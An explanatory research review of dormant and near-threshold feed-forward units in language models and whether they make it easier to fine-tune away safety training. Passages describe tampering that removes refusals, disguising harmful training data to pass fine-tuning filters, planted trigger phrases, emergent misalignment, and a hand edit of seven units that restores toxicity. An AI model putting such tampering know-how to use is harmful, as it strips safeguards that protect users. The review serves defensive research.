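# Dormant and near-threshold units and the ease of fine-tuning language models into harmful behaviour

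## What are dormant and near-threshold units, and what is the claim about them?

A large language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Almost all these models are transformers, which alternate between attention blocks and feed-forward blocks. Attention blocks move information between positions in the text. Feed-forward blocks process each position separately and contain most of the model's parameters. Each feed-forward block consists of thousands of units, also called neurons. Some units do almost nothing on nearly all text, and researchers call these dormant.

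Dormant units have mostly interested two groups. Engineers want to skip the computation wasted on them. Researchers who study how networks learn suspect that networks lose the ability to learn new things as dormant units accumulate.

Dormant units may also matter for safety. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has a model's weights can undo that training with a little more fine-tuning. Dormant units seem a likely place for the extra fine-tuning to take effect. If so, developers could make a model harder to corrupt by deleting those units before release or putting them to use. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would involve varying the share of dormant units in otherwise similar models and measuring how easily each model picks up harmful behaviour. The evidence therefore has to come from related work, in which researchers use "dormant",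 "dead" and "sparse" to mean different things, so definitions matter more than usual.

### Inside one unit

The block receives a vector x that represents the text at one position. Each unit multiplies every entry of x by a corresponding incoming weight and adds the products to get its pre-activation, z = k · x, where k is the vector of incoming weights. Some designs also add a constant. An activation function φ turns z into the unit's activation, h = φ(z). The unit then contributes the vector hv, where v is the vector of its outgoing weights. The block's output is the sum of the contributions from all n units, h₁v₁ + … + hₙvₙ.

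The letters k and v come from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats a unit's incoming weights as a key and its outgoing weights as a value. The key determines which inputs the unit responds to, and the value determines what it adds when it responds. If h is zero, the unit adds nothing, whatever its value. The fairly small, 1.5-billion-parameter model trained in *Stochastic activations* (Lomeli, Douze and colleagues, 2025) has 28 layers of 8,960 units, or about 250,000 key-value pairs.

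Whether a unit can fall completely silent depends on φ. The simplest choice is ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero: max(0, z). *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) proposed a smooth alternative, z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A close relative, SiLU or Swish, is z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). For large positive z the three nearly agree. They part ways on the negative side:

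| z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | −0.000000006 | −0.015 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.86 |

ReLU outputs exactly zero for every negative input. GELU and SiLU approach zero as their input z becomes very negative, but for finite z they equal zero only at z = 0.

Most current models use "gated" units, in which each unit has a second vector of incoming weights, g, and multiplies two numbers together. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several gated designs, including SwiGLU, whose activation is h = SiLU(g · x) × (k · x). The gated versions predicted missing text a little better than plain ones of equal size, though Shazeer offered no explanation. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as still the most widely adopted gated design, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Gated units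 are harder to interpret than plain ones. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, point out that both factors can take either sign, so the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The activation is small when either factor is close to zero, though people usually think of the gate, g · x, as what turns the unit on or off.

When Lomeli and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU, 94.8% of the activations were exactly zero, compared with 0.0002% when they used SiLU. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, say that current models generally have many values near zero but none that are strictly zero by design. *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) reports that about 70% of the inputs to SiLU in Meta's LLaMA-2 are negative, and counts the corresponding outputs as close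 to zero. That is too loose for inputs not far below zero, since SiLU reaches its lowest value, about −0.28, when the input is near −1.3.

Strictly dead units, whose output is exactly zero on every input tested, occur in models with ReLU somewhere in the block. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) surveys newer variants, including squared ReLU, that restore these zeros with little loss of quality. In a SwiGLU model, however, researchers have to decide how small a unit's output must be to count as dormant.

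### The dormancy score

The 94.8% is a share of activations, counted token by token, and is usually called activation sparsity, so it does not mean that 94.8% of the units are dead. A unit that fires on one token in twenty is off 95% of the time but may still be important to the model's output when it fires.

Dormancy is a property of a unit over a whole dataset. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition that most later work uses. They were studying networks that learn to play video games by trial and error. For each unit i, take the average size of its activation over a dataset D, ignoring the sign:

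aᵢ = average of |hᵢ(x)| over all inputs x in D

Then divide by the average of that quantity over the n units of the same layer:

sᵢ = aᵢ / [(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n]

A unit is dormant if its score sᵢ is at or below a chosen threshold τ. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, carried the definition over to text. A language model computes an activation at every position of every sequence, so their average runs over positions as well as sequences:

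aᵢ = [sum of |hᵢ(x, j)| over all sequences x and positions j] / (number of sequences × length of a sequence)

They set the threshold at 0.01.

Suppose a layer has four units, with average absolute activations of 2.0, 1.5, 0.49 and 0.01. The layer average is 1, so each unit's score equals its average absolute activation. At a threshold of 0.01, only the last unit is dormant. The third unit's score is well below average but still well above the threshold.

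Because the score is relative to the layer average, a unit can become dormant without changing. Suppose the most active unit in the example rises from 2.0 to 198 while the other three stay the same. The layer average is now 50, and the third unit's score falls from 0.49 to 0.0098, which makes it dormant. The threshold is also a matter of judgement. Sokar and colleagues used zero for much of their analysis and 0.1 for most of their experiments on reviving units. The score also leaves out the outgoing weights, so a unit with low activation but very large outgoing weights can matter more than its score suggests. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative measure that multiplies activation by the size of a unit's weights. Lomeli and colleagues use weights alone, counting a unit as dead if the length of its incoming weight vector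 is less than a thousandth of the average in its layer. Counts of "dead neurons" from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

For smooth functions like GELU, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues warn against reading dormancy as exact inactivity. It flags units that contribute comparatively little.

The dataset used to measure dormancy matters even more than the threshold. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their models on eight languages, including Japanese and Russian, but measured dormancy on 256 sequences of Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight. A unit that responds only to Japanese characters could easily score near zero on that sample without being spare. So could a unit that responds only to chemical formulas, or to a secret trigger phrase that somebody has planted in the training data. A score near zero shows only that a unit is dormant on the text tested. Whether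 it has a function on other text is a separate question, and may be the more important one for safety.

### Near-threshold units

The score also indicates little about how hard a unit would be to activate. For example, two ReLU units with pre-activations of −0.05 and −5 on the same token both output zero, so both count as silent. The smallest change to the incoming weights that would raise a pre-activation z to zero has length |z| / ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. If ‖x‖ is 10, the first unit needs a change of 0.005 and the second a change of 0.5.

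With SiLU, the two activations are about −0.024 and −0.033, so the unit that is much further from switching on looks slightly more active in magnitude.

A near-threshold unit is mostly off, but its pre-activation is so close to the switching point that a small change in the weights would turn it on. This is a working definition, not a standard one. It doesn't specify on how many tokens the pre-activation must be that close, or how small the change must be, which depends on how far a given round of training moves the weights. Smooth activation functions have no sharp switching point, so z = 0 (or a zero gate, in a gated unit) serves as one by convention. The idea is still useful because a unit just below zero might behave very differently under further training from a unit far below it, and the dormancy score doesn't distinguish them.

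Dormant units are different from "dead features". Interpretability researchers often study features, which are directions in a model's activations that stand for concepts and usually involve many units at once. To find features, they train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations. Some of the features it learns are dead, meaning they never activate on any input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with identical settings on different models and got almost no dead features on the language model GPT-2 and 72% on the protein model AlphaFold3. Much of the difference went away when they subtracted the average activation before training the autoencoder. Dead features of this sort are largely a fault in the autoencoder, so they don't show how many idle units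 the model itself has.

### Fine-tuning, safeguards and tampering

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. A narrow fine-tune uses data about a single topic or behaviour, such as a few thousand examples of one kind of code.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory, so many people use a low-rank adapter instead. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices alongside each weight matrix. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), slightly simplified, the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx, where W is the frozen matrix, A maps the input down to r numbers, and B maps those r numbers back up. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. After training, one can add BA to W and no longer need a separate adapter. A matrix of 1,536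 by 8,960 has about 13.8 million entries, while its adapter with r = 8 has about 84,000. On GPT-3, the method reduced the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Even a small adapter on the incoming weights can shift the pre-activation of every unit in the layer, including the silent ones.

Here, a safeguard is a property trained into a model's weights that keeps the model from producing harmful output. One example is a tendency to refuse requests for help with weapons. Tampering is changing a released model's weights to remove a safeguard, most often by fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for tampering, reports as background that a few harmful examples can be enough to suppress refusals, and that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards by accident. Anyone can tamper with a model whose weights are public. Companies that keep their weights private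 may still sell fine-tuning as a service, and attackers can disguise harmful training data to get it past the provider's filters.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, define emergent misalignment as fine-tuning on a narrow task leading to harmful behaviour in unrelated domains. In the standard case, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies, a model fine-tuned on code with security holes starts giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The breadth of the change raises the question of where in the network such a small dataset has its effect.

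### Three claims and three accounts

The idea that dormant units make models easy to corrupt bundles together several claims, and they can come apart.

One version of the claim is that a model with more dormant or near-threshold units learns new behaviour faster, or from fewer examples. Testing this would require models that match in size, training data and skill but differ in their share of such units. One would then count the training steps each model needs to reach a given rate of harmful answers.

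Another claim is that harmful fine-tuning stores its effect mainly in units that were dormant or nearly dormant beforehand. This can be tested by fine-tuning a model, switching those units off again, and checking whether the harmful behaviour goes away while the model's other behaviour stays the same.

The practical claim is that deleting or reviving these units before release makes tampering harder. Deleting, or pruning, a unit means setting its weights to zero. Reviving, or recycling, follows the procedure of Sokar and colleagues, which gives a dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the unit can learn again while the network's output hardly changes.

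The storage claim could be true and the removal claim false if fine-tuning uses busy units when no idle ones are available. The speed claim could also be true without the storage claim, if idle units were only a by-product of some other trait that makes a model easy to change.

These claims rest on an assumption about the role of silent units in training, and there are three accounts of that role. The first is that silent units are spare capacity, which new behaviour can use without disturbing the old. The second is that they hinder learning. Sokar and colleagues found that a game-playing network with many dormant units fitted a new target less well than a freshly initialised one, which is the reverse of what the spare-capacity account would suggest. Klein and colleagues caution that dormant units may be a symptom of lost learning ability and not its cause. The third account is that silent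 units hardly matter, because fine-tuning works on structure that is already active. Vetter and colleagues lean towards this view of emergent misalignment. They report that harmful fine-tuning amplifies features the model acquired in pre-training, such as those for deception and sarcasm, and suppresses features relevant to safety. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* emphasises the erosion of existing alignment, which also does not require idle units.

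The accounts disagree about tampering in ways that an experiment could pick up:

| Account | Effect of more dormant units on tampering | Effect of pruning them | Effect of recycling them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare room | Easier | Harder | No harder, unless further training fills the revived units |
| Hindrance | Harder | Little change | Easier |
| Reuse | Little change | Little change | Little change |

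Pruning and recycling often appear together as remedies for dormant units, but pruning removes capacity, while recycling adds working capacity that whoever fine-tunes the model next can use. Under all three accounts, recycling alone does not protect a model.

The accounts can also each be right about different units. A ReLU unit that is off on every training example receives no training signal through its own activation and may be useless to an attacker, while a near-threshold unit in the same layer could be one that an attacker can use with only a small fine-tune. A single figure for the share of dormant units would not distinguish between the two.

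## How many dormant units do language models have?

Published counts of unused units range from none to more than 70% of a layer. Part of that variation comes from researchers using different criteria for an unused unit and testing different amounts of text. The rest is a real difference between models, much of which seems to come from how developers trained them.

### Early counts in ReLU models

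Counting dead units in a ReLU model only requires running it on a lot of text and noting which units never fire. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) did this for OPT, a family of models from Meta with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. They used more than 20 million tokens of text, including Wikipedia, Reddit, legal documents, medical abstracts, mathematics and code. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the units never fired. The layers with many dead units were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more dead units than smaller ones.

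Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly recognise words and short phrases. These are limited in number, so a wide layer can dedicate units to them and still have some left over. Later layers have to represent finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the units. The live units in the early layers are consistent with this explanation. The largest model had 5,351 units that each fired for just a few tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather".

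A unit that fires very rarely may not fire at all in a sample of 20 million tokens. If it doesn't, and we treat the tokens as independent draws, we can be 95% confident that it fires less than about once in 7 million tokens of similar text. This bound doesn't apply to text unlike the sample, such as a planted trigger phrase.

Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, found an apparently opposite result in T5-Base, a much smaller Google model with ReLU. Only about 3% of its activations are nonzero for a given token, but not because most units are dead. They ran a trained T5-Base on 409,600 tokens of web text, and every unit in the first layer fired at least once. The rarest fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four times, while 99% of the units fired on more than 1% of tokens. The other layers were similar.

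Both findings can be true, because a layer can be mostly zeros for two different reasons. In T5, each unit fires on its own small share of tokens, while in OPT's early layers, many units never fire at all. Sample size can't explain this difference, because Voita and colleagues tested OPT on about fifty times as much text, which should have turned up fewer dead units. Width is a more likely explanation, since the largest OPT model has more than 35,000 units per layer and T5-Base has 3,072, which leaves far more room for unused units in OPT. But the models also differ in training data and training task, so width may not be the whole explanation.

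### Why 93% zeros does not mean 93% dormant

Some recent models have gone back to ReLU-like activation functions, and they show high sparsity too. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that 92.7% of feed-forward activations were zero in Nemotron-H-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model that uses squared ReLU.

Suppose a share d of the units is dead and the others fire, on average, on a share r of the tokens. The share of nonzero activations is then

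(1 − d) × r

which for Nemotron-H-8B is 0.073. That is the result one would get if no unit were dead and each fired on 7.3% of tokens. It is also the result if half the units were dead and the rest fired on 14.6% of tokens. Sparsity per token puts an upper limit on the dead share and otherwise leaves it open. Zhu and colleagues do note that different tokens activate different units, which counts against the extreme case where the same 7.3% of units do all the work.

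Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, measured both quantities in one model. It had six layers, each with 32,768 ReLU units, and they trained it on web text. The table gives the percentage of units that fire:

| Layer | On an average token | At least once in 512 tokens | At least once in 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
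| 2 | 6.8 | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 58.8 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 54.2 | 73.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 50.7 | 86.1 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 58.0 | 95.6 |

For a single token, a smaller share of units fires in the last layer than in the first. Over 8,192 tokens, though, nearly all of the last layer's units fire at least once, while 87% of the first layer's units never do. Some of these silent units are probably rare rather than unused, because a unit that fires as rarely as the rarest one in T5 would have about an 8% chance of firing in a sample this small.

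### When units go silent

Wild and Anderson also tracked when units switched off. Very few did so in the first 8,000 training steps, which included the period with the highest learning rate. The number then rose sharply and had levelled off by step 50,000 of a million (whether it stays level in models trained for very long is part of the debate about plasticity). This timing suggests a more systematic cause than the usual explanation, which is that an unusual batch of data happens to produce a large update that pushes a unit out of range of its inputs. If that explanation were right, most units should die while updates are largest.

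Another group of units, about 5% of a layer, was off before training began and never turned on. The share ranged from almost nothing in the last layer to nearly 7% in the middle ones. In the last layer, 12.5% of the units were off in the first batch, but nearly all of them turned on later. A unit can turn on without any change to its own weights, because training also changes the earlier layers, which changes the unit's inputs.

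Two further experiments bear on whether models need their silent units. At step 50,000, Wild and Anderson took every unit that was off in the current batch, about 30% of the total, and forced it to stay at zero for the rest of training. Accuracy didn't change, but when they silenced the same share of units at random, performance collapsed. They also trained a new model whose layers had only as many units as an earlier model had ended up using. The new model performed substantially worse and again left a similar share of its units unused. Its first layer started with 7,455 units and ended up using 1,364. So silent units can be dispensable late in training, or when a developer prunes a finished model, even if the model would have been worse without them from the start.

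Training at the standard learning rate of 0.003 left about 30% of all units unused, compared with 23% at 0.001. In the first layer, the figures were 87% and 63%.

Ren and Liu (2025), in *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity*, avoided the problem of rare inputs by using an artificial language with a five-character alphabet and texts exactly five characters long. It has only 3,125 texts, so they could test all of them. In their largest model, nearly 10% of the units never fired on any text, so these units are dead for that language.

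The number of dead units rose in jumps, which tended to coincide with sudden spikes in the training loss. It also depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam, a standard choice for language models, produced both loss spikes and a rise in dead units, while plain gradient descent with momentum produced neither. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. RMSprop, which does the same division but lacks Adam's momentum, led to unstable training and more dead units. These models were tiny, and the link to loss spikes is a correlation, so it is unclear how much of this applies to large models.

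### Current models

Counting zeros doesn't work for SwiGLU models, so Szatkowski and colleagues (ICLR 2026) test how many activations can be removed with little loss of accuracy. For each token, they rank a layer's activations by absolute size, keep the largest until these add up to a fraction p of the total, and set the rest to zero. If the activations are 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4 and p is 0.9, the last two are set to zero and the sparsity is 50%. They repeat this for many values of p. A model's "critical sparsity" is the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy.

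Critical sparsity tends to grow with model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, Szatkowski and colleagues found that it rises from 50% at 1 billion parameters to 74% at 27 billion. In Meta's Llama 3 models it rises from 44% at 1 billion to 52% at 8 billion. The Qwen2.5 family is less regular, with 71% at 3 billion, 61% at 7 billion and 66% at 32 billion. Training a model to follow instructions can raise critical sparsity, to 84% for the largest Gemma. Critical sparsity also varies considerably between tasks.

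These figures are also per token. The rule picks a new set of activations for every token, so a model with a critical sparsity of 74% could have no dormant units at all. Attention heads, the parallel components of an attention block, show a similar pattern. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that switching off more than 12% of heads, on average across 14 models, caused almost no loss of accuracy on a standard test, but which heads are inactive depends on the input.

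A unit can still affect a language model's output when its gate is negative, so treating every such unit as off, a shortcut that carries over from ReLU, is unreliable. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They chose a small group of units whose pre-activations are distributed very differently from a bell curve, and set only those units' negative gate values to zero, as ReLU would. Doing this to 1% of the units in each layer clearly damaged all three models' grammar, and doing it to 2% doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in Llama and Mistral. Negative values carry information because some are further below zero than others, and a smooth activation function preserves some of that difference. In one unit of an older model, Pythia 1.4B, the words "for" and "the"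 both produce negative pre-activations, but one is much further below zero than the other.

Negative values matter much less in most units. In Mistral, Kong and colleagues had to remove the negative values of about half the units, choosing the most ordinary ones, to raise perplexity as much as removing those of the special 1% did. A negative gate is therefore often a fair sign that a unit is contributing little, but a count of dormant units that relies on it will include some essential units.

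Direct counts of dormant units in current gated models are rare. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) provides two, both for models trained with Muon, a newer optimizer. A unit counted as dead if its typical activation was less than 5% of the layer's median and its incoming weights would get less than 1% of the average unit's share of a Muon update. In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of 524,288 units (1.1%) qualified, most of them in the early layers. In Laguna-XS.2, which has one ordinary feed-forward layer followed by layers of a different design, 28.6% of the ordinary layer's 8,192 units qualified.

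Almost exactly the same units were dead on web text, code and mathematics. This is decent evidence that they are idle rather than specialised in one kind of text, although tests on ordinary public datasets can't rule out that they respond to something very rare. Dewulf and colleagues call the counts preliminary, partly because they could examine only the finished models and not their training. Their explanation is that Muon transforms the update for a whole weight matrix at once. Under this transformation, a unit with persistently small gradients also gets persistently small updates, so it keeps falling further behind. When they evened out the updates across units in their own models, the dead units disappeared.

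### The same model with and without unused units

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, provide the clearest evidence that the share of dormant units depends on training choices. They trained 30-million-parameter language models with GELU units on a collection of simple short stories, keeping the architecture the same but varying the training rule. They counted a unit as nearly unused if its outgoing weight vector was less than a tenth as long as the average in its block.

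Adam with L2 decay and AdamW differ in how they apply weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. Adam with L2 decay adds the shrinkage term to the gradient, then divides the sum by the gradient's typical size. If a unit has tiny gradients, this division magnifies the shrinkage and drives the unit's weights towards zero. AdamW, the more common choice today, applies the shrinkage separately, so small gradients don't magnify it.

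| Training rule | Nearly unused units | Validation loss (lower is better) | Tolerance to random deletion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam with L2 decay | 23.9% | 1.378 | 0.422 |
| Adam with L2 decay, balanced for each unit | 1.3% | 1.367 | 0.489 |
| AdamW | 0.9% | 1.330 | 0.487 |

With Adam and L2 decay, about half the units in the first two of the six blocks ended up nearly unused. The AdamW runs don't isolate the cause on their own because they also used a different decay strength. In the middle row, which isolates it better, Sager and colleagues scaled each unit's decay to the size of its gradient while keeping the average decay the same, and the number of nearly unused units fell by 95%.

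The model with many unused units was slightly worse at prediction. Deleting units at random also harmed it more, even though many of the deleted units did nothing, because each of its active units contributed more to its predictions.

AdamW doesn't guarantee a low count. Wild and Anderson also used it, and about 30% of their units were still inactive, though their model was much wider, used ReLU, and was assessed by a criterion based on activations. The criteria can disagree because a unit with tiny outgoing weights may still fire often. Even so, two developers could train the same architecture on the same data and unintentionally end up with very different numbers of idle units. A direct test of harmful fine-tuning would need two models with nearly equal loss but different numbers of nearly unused units. The balanced version offers a way to build such a pair, with 24% of units nearly unused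 in one model and 1% in the other.

### The missing count

None of these figures measures how many silent units are close to switching on, and that number is unknown for current models. Kong and colleagues plot the pre-activations of individual units, but not the share of all units that lie just below the switching point. Measuring that share should not take much computing power. Voita and colleagues examined a 66-billion-parameter model on a single GPU by loading one layer at a time, and a similar pass could record how far each mostly silent unit is from switching on, relative to the size of its input.

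In their masking experiment, Wild and Anderson took the units that were silent at step 50,000 and held them at zero, and accuracy did not fall. This suggests indirectly that not many of those units had been about to become useful. But the model went on training on the same kind of text, which required little change in the model. Fine-tuning on new data might use units that more of the original training would have left silent.

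## What can a small fine-tune do to a unit that is off or nearly off?

Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the training loss changes as that weight changes. A weight with zero gradient is not adjusted. The effect fine-tuning can have on a silent unit therefore depends on how much gradient reaches it, which differs greatly between units just below the switching point and units far below it.

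### The gradient for one unit

Suppose a unit has a constant b, usually called a bias, so that its pre-activation is z = k · x + b and it adds φ(z)v to the block's output. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output at one position in the text. Moving the output a short way in the opposite direction to G lowers the loss. The chain rule then gives

gradient on v = φ(z) G

gradient on k = (G · v) φ′(z) x

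gradient on b = (G · v) φ′(z)

where φ′(z) is the slope of the activation function at z. The outgoing weights learn in proportion to the unit's activation. The incoming weights learn in proportion to the slope, and to how closely v lines up with G. (A recycled unit starts with v at zero, so its incoming weights can't learn until v has moved.)

When a ReLU unit is off, its activation and slope are both zero, so all three gradients are zero, whether z is −0.05 or −5. If the unit is off on every token of the fine-tuning data, the loss never changes its weights.

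Smooth activation functions behave differently:

| z | ReLU slope | GELU slope | SiLU slope | SiLU activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.07 | −0.27 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| −8 | 0 | −0.00000000000004 | −0.002 | −0.003 |

Suppose the input has length 10, G · v is −1 (so the loss falls as the activation rises), the learning rate is 0.001 and b stays fixed. One step of plain gradient descent then changes z by 0.1 times the activation function's slope at z. A SiLU unit at −0.1 rises by 0.045 on the first step and crosses zero on the third. A SiLU unit at −8 falls by about 0.0002 on the first step, away from zero.

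A SiLU unit with an input well below −1.28 moves the wrong way because SiLU has its lowest point at about −1.28 and rises back towards zero to the left of it. When a higher activation would reduce the loss, the gradient makes an input of −8 even more negative. When a lower activation would help, the input rises, but only as far as −1.28. The gradient from that token doesn't carry the unit past the switching point in either case. The same applies to GELU, which has its lowest point at about −0.75.

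These points suggest a less arbitrary boundary for near-threshold units, since the definition so far hasn't specified how close to the threshold a unit must be. The gradient from a single token can turn on a SiLU unit whose input on that token is between −1.28 and zero. Below −1.28, the change has to come from another source, such as the gradients from other tokens, which update the same incoming weights.

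### Gated units

In a SwiGLU unit, write a = g · x for the gate and u = k · x for the other factor, so that the activation is SiLU(a) × u. The gradients become

gradient on v = SiLU(a) u G

gradient on k = (G · v) SiLU(a) x

gradient on g = (G · v) SiLU′(a) u x

A closed gate therefore also shrinks the gradient on k. With the gate at −8, k learns about 270 times more slowly than with the gate at 1. With the gate at −0.1, k still learns slowly, but the gate's slope is 0.45, so the gate can open and the other weights can then start learning. This requires u to be well away from zero, because u multiplies the gate's gradient.

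Gerstner and Schütze give another example of a negative gate that matters. The unit is in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model, and its weights relate to the word "again". Its activations are small when both factors are negative, but the largest of these occur where "again" is a plausible next word, such as after "once". The large positive activations had no obvious pattern.

### Adam evens out the steps, but not their effects

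Most fine-tuning uses Adam or a variant of it. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average s of its square, and changes the weight by

−η × m / (√s + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant, typically 10⁻⁸. A weight whose gradient is always 1 moves by η at each step. A weight whose gradient is always 0.000001 moves by 0.99η. So a tiny gradient can produce a normal-sized step, provided that its sign is consistent. If the sign keeps flipping, m stays near zero. An off ReLU unit gains nothing, because a gradient of exactly zero remains zero after the division.

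Early in training, Adam behaves much like a rule that uses only the sign of each gradient. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) uses this similarity and reports that fine-tuning with such a rule gave results comparable to Adam's.

This equalises how far the weights of deeply dormant and active units move, but not how much their activations change. Moving the pre-activation of a SiLU unit by 0.1 changes its activation by about 0.0002 at −8 and by about 0.05 at −0.1. Adam also keeps the sign of a steady gradient, so SiLU's minimum at −1.28 is still a barrier.

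Plain gradient descent changes a unit's outgoing weights v by −ηφ(z)G, which changes the unit's contribution to the output by −ηφ(z)²G. A unit with an activation of −0.05 has 1/400 of the effect of a unit with an activation of 1. With Adam, the size of the step no longer depends on the activation, so the ratio is 1/20. The effect of one such unit is negligible, but a layer can have thousands of them.

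Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found what looks like this effect in GPT-2 Medium, a small model with GELU units. They made it less toxic with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected continuations. They used the RMSprop optimizer, which evens out step sizes much as Adam does. Training shifted the inputs to later layers, but most of the outgoing vectors in the blocks just before moved the opposite way. These changes still contributed to the shift because most of those units were off, with slightly negative activations, and multiplying a change by a negative number reverses its direction.

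Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this causally in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* by giving groups of units in the original GPT-2 Medium the activations they have after DPO. The original model had a toxicity score of 0.545, and the full DPO model scored 0.210. Changing only units with positive activations and toxic outgoing vectors lowered the score to 0.407. Adding units with negative average activations, whose outgoing vectors point away from toxicity, lowered it to 0.216. In GPT-2 a negative average means a unit is mostly off, so mostly-off units accounted for much of the reduction. The same addition lowered the score from 0.502 to 0.307 in Mistral 7B, but there a negative activation can also come from an open gate.

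So a fine-tune can use silent units without turning them on. This gives some support to the spare-room account, although these units were silent on one set of prompts and may be active on other text.

### Shifts from earlier layers

Changes in earlier layers can also turn a unit on, even a ReLU unit whose own weights get no gradient. If the unit's input moves from x to x + d, its pre-activation changes by k · d, where k is its incoming weight vector. For example, if k has length 1 and the pre-activation is −0.5, moving the input by 0.5 in the direction of k brings the pre-activation to zero. For an input of length 10, that is a change of 5%.

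In Lee and colleagues' model, the shift went the other way and turned units off. The units that promote toxic words had almost the same weights after DPO as before, but their activations had dropped. They then multiplied the incoming weights of just seven units, out of about 98,000, by ten. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above the original model's 0.453, and perplexity hardly changed.

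This suggests that a small fine-tune could corrupt a model even if it has no spare capacity, because safety training can leave harmful units quiet but intact, and a small change can restore their function. However, Lee and colleagues made the change by hand in a small, old model, and changing seven units may not be enough in other models. When Yang and colleagues changed only the 256 units most aligned with toxicity, they reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model.

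Low-rank adapters combine both routes. An adapter on the incoming weights adds BAx to the layer's pre-activations. With r = 8, the shifts of all 8,960 units in a layer like the one in Lomeli and colleagues' model are therefore weighted sums of the same eight numbers, the entries of Ax. The adapter does not shift a ReLU unit that is off on every training token, because that unit's row of B gets no gradient and stays at its starting value of zero. Adapters in earlier layers can still shift the unit by changing its input.

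### Training only the biases

A unit's bias sets its switching point, so training only biases is a fairly direct test of whether moving switching points can change behaviour. Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021), in *BitFit*, froze the other weights of BERT, an early Google language model, and trained its biases along with a small output classifier. They used a standard set of language tasks:

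| What they trained, besides the classifier | Share of weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 62.1 |
| Biases of feed-forward units | 0.03% | 80.0 |
| All biases | 0.09% | 82.4 |
| Randomly chosen weights | 0.09% | 78.5 |
| Everything | 100% | 82.3 |

Adjusting only the feed-forward units' switching points achieved almost nine-tenths of the improvement from full fine-tuning. But this shifts the pre-activations of frequently active units as well as rarely active ones, and random weights did nearly as well, so the result doesn't single out near-threshold units. It does show that a model can perform a new task after only a small change.

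Many current models have no biases, so recent studies add them. In *BEFT*, Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2025) tested several models, including LLaMA2-7B, and found that the most useful attention bias is the one on the "values", the vectors that attention averages. The averaging weights sum to one, so this bias adds a constant vector to the attention output. That vector then shifts the input to the feed-forward units.

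In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained only one added vector per layer, using reinforcement learning on maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 66.0% to 87.2% on a test of school-level word problems, the same score as with full training. In other cases, training only the vectors gave scores several points below full training, and in some it gave higher scores.

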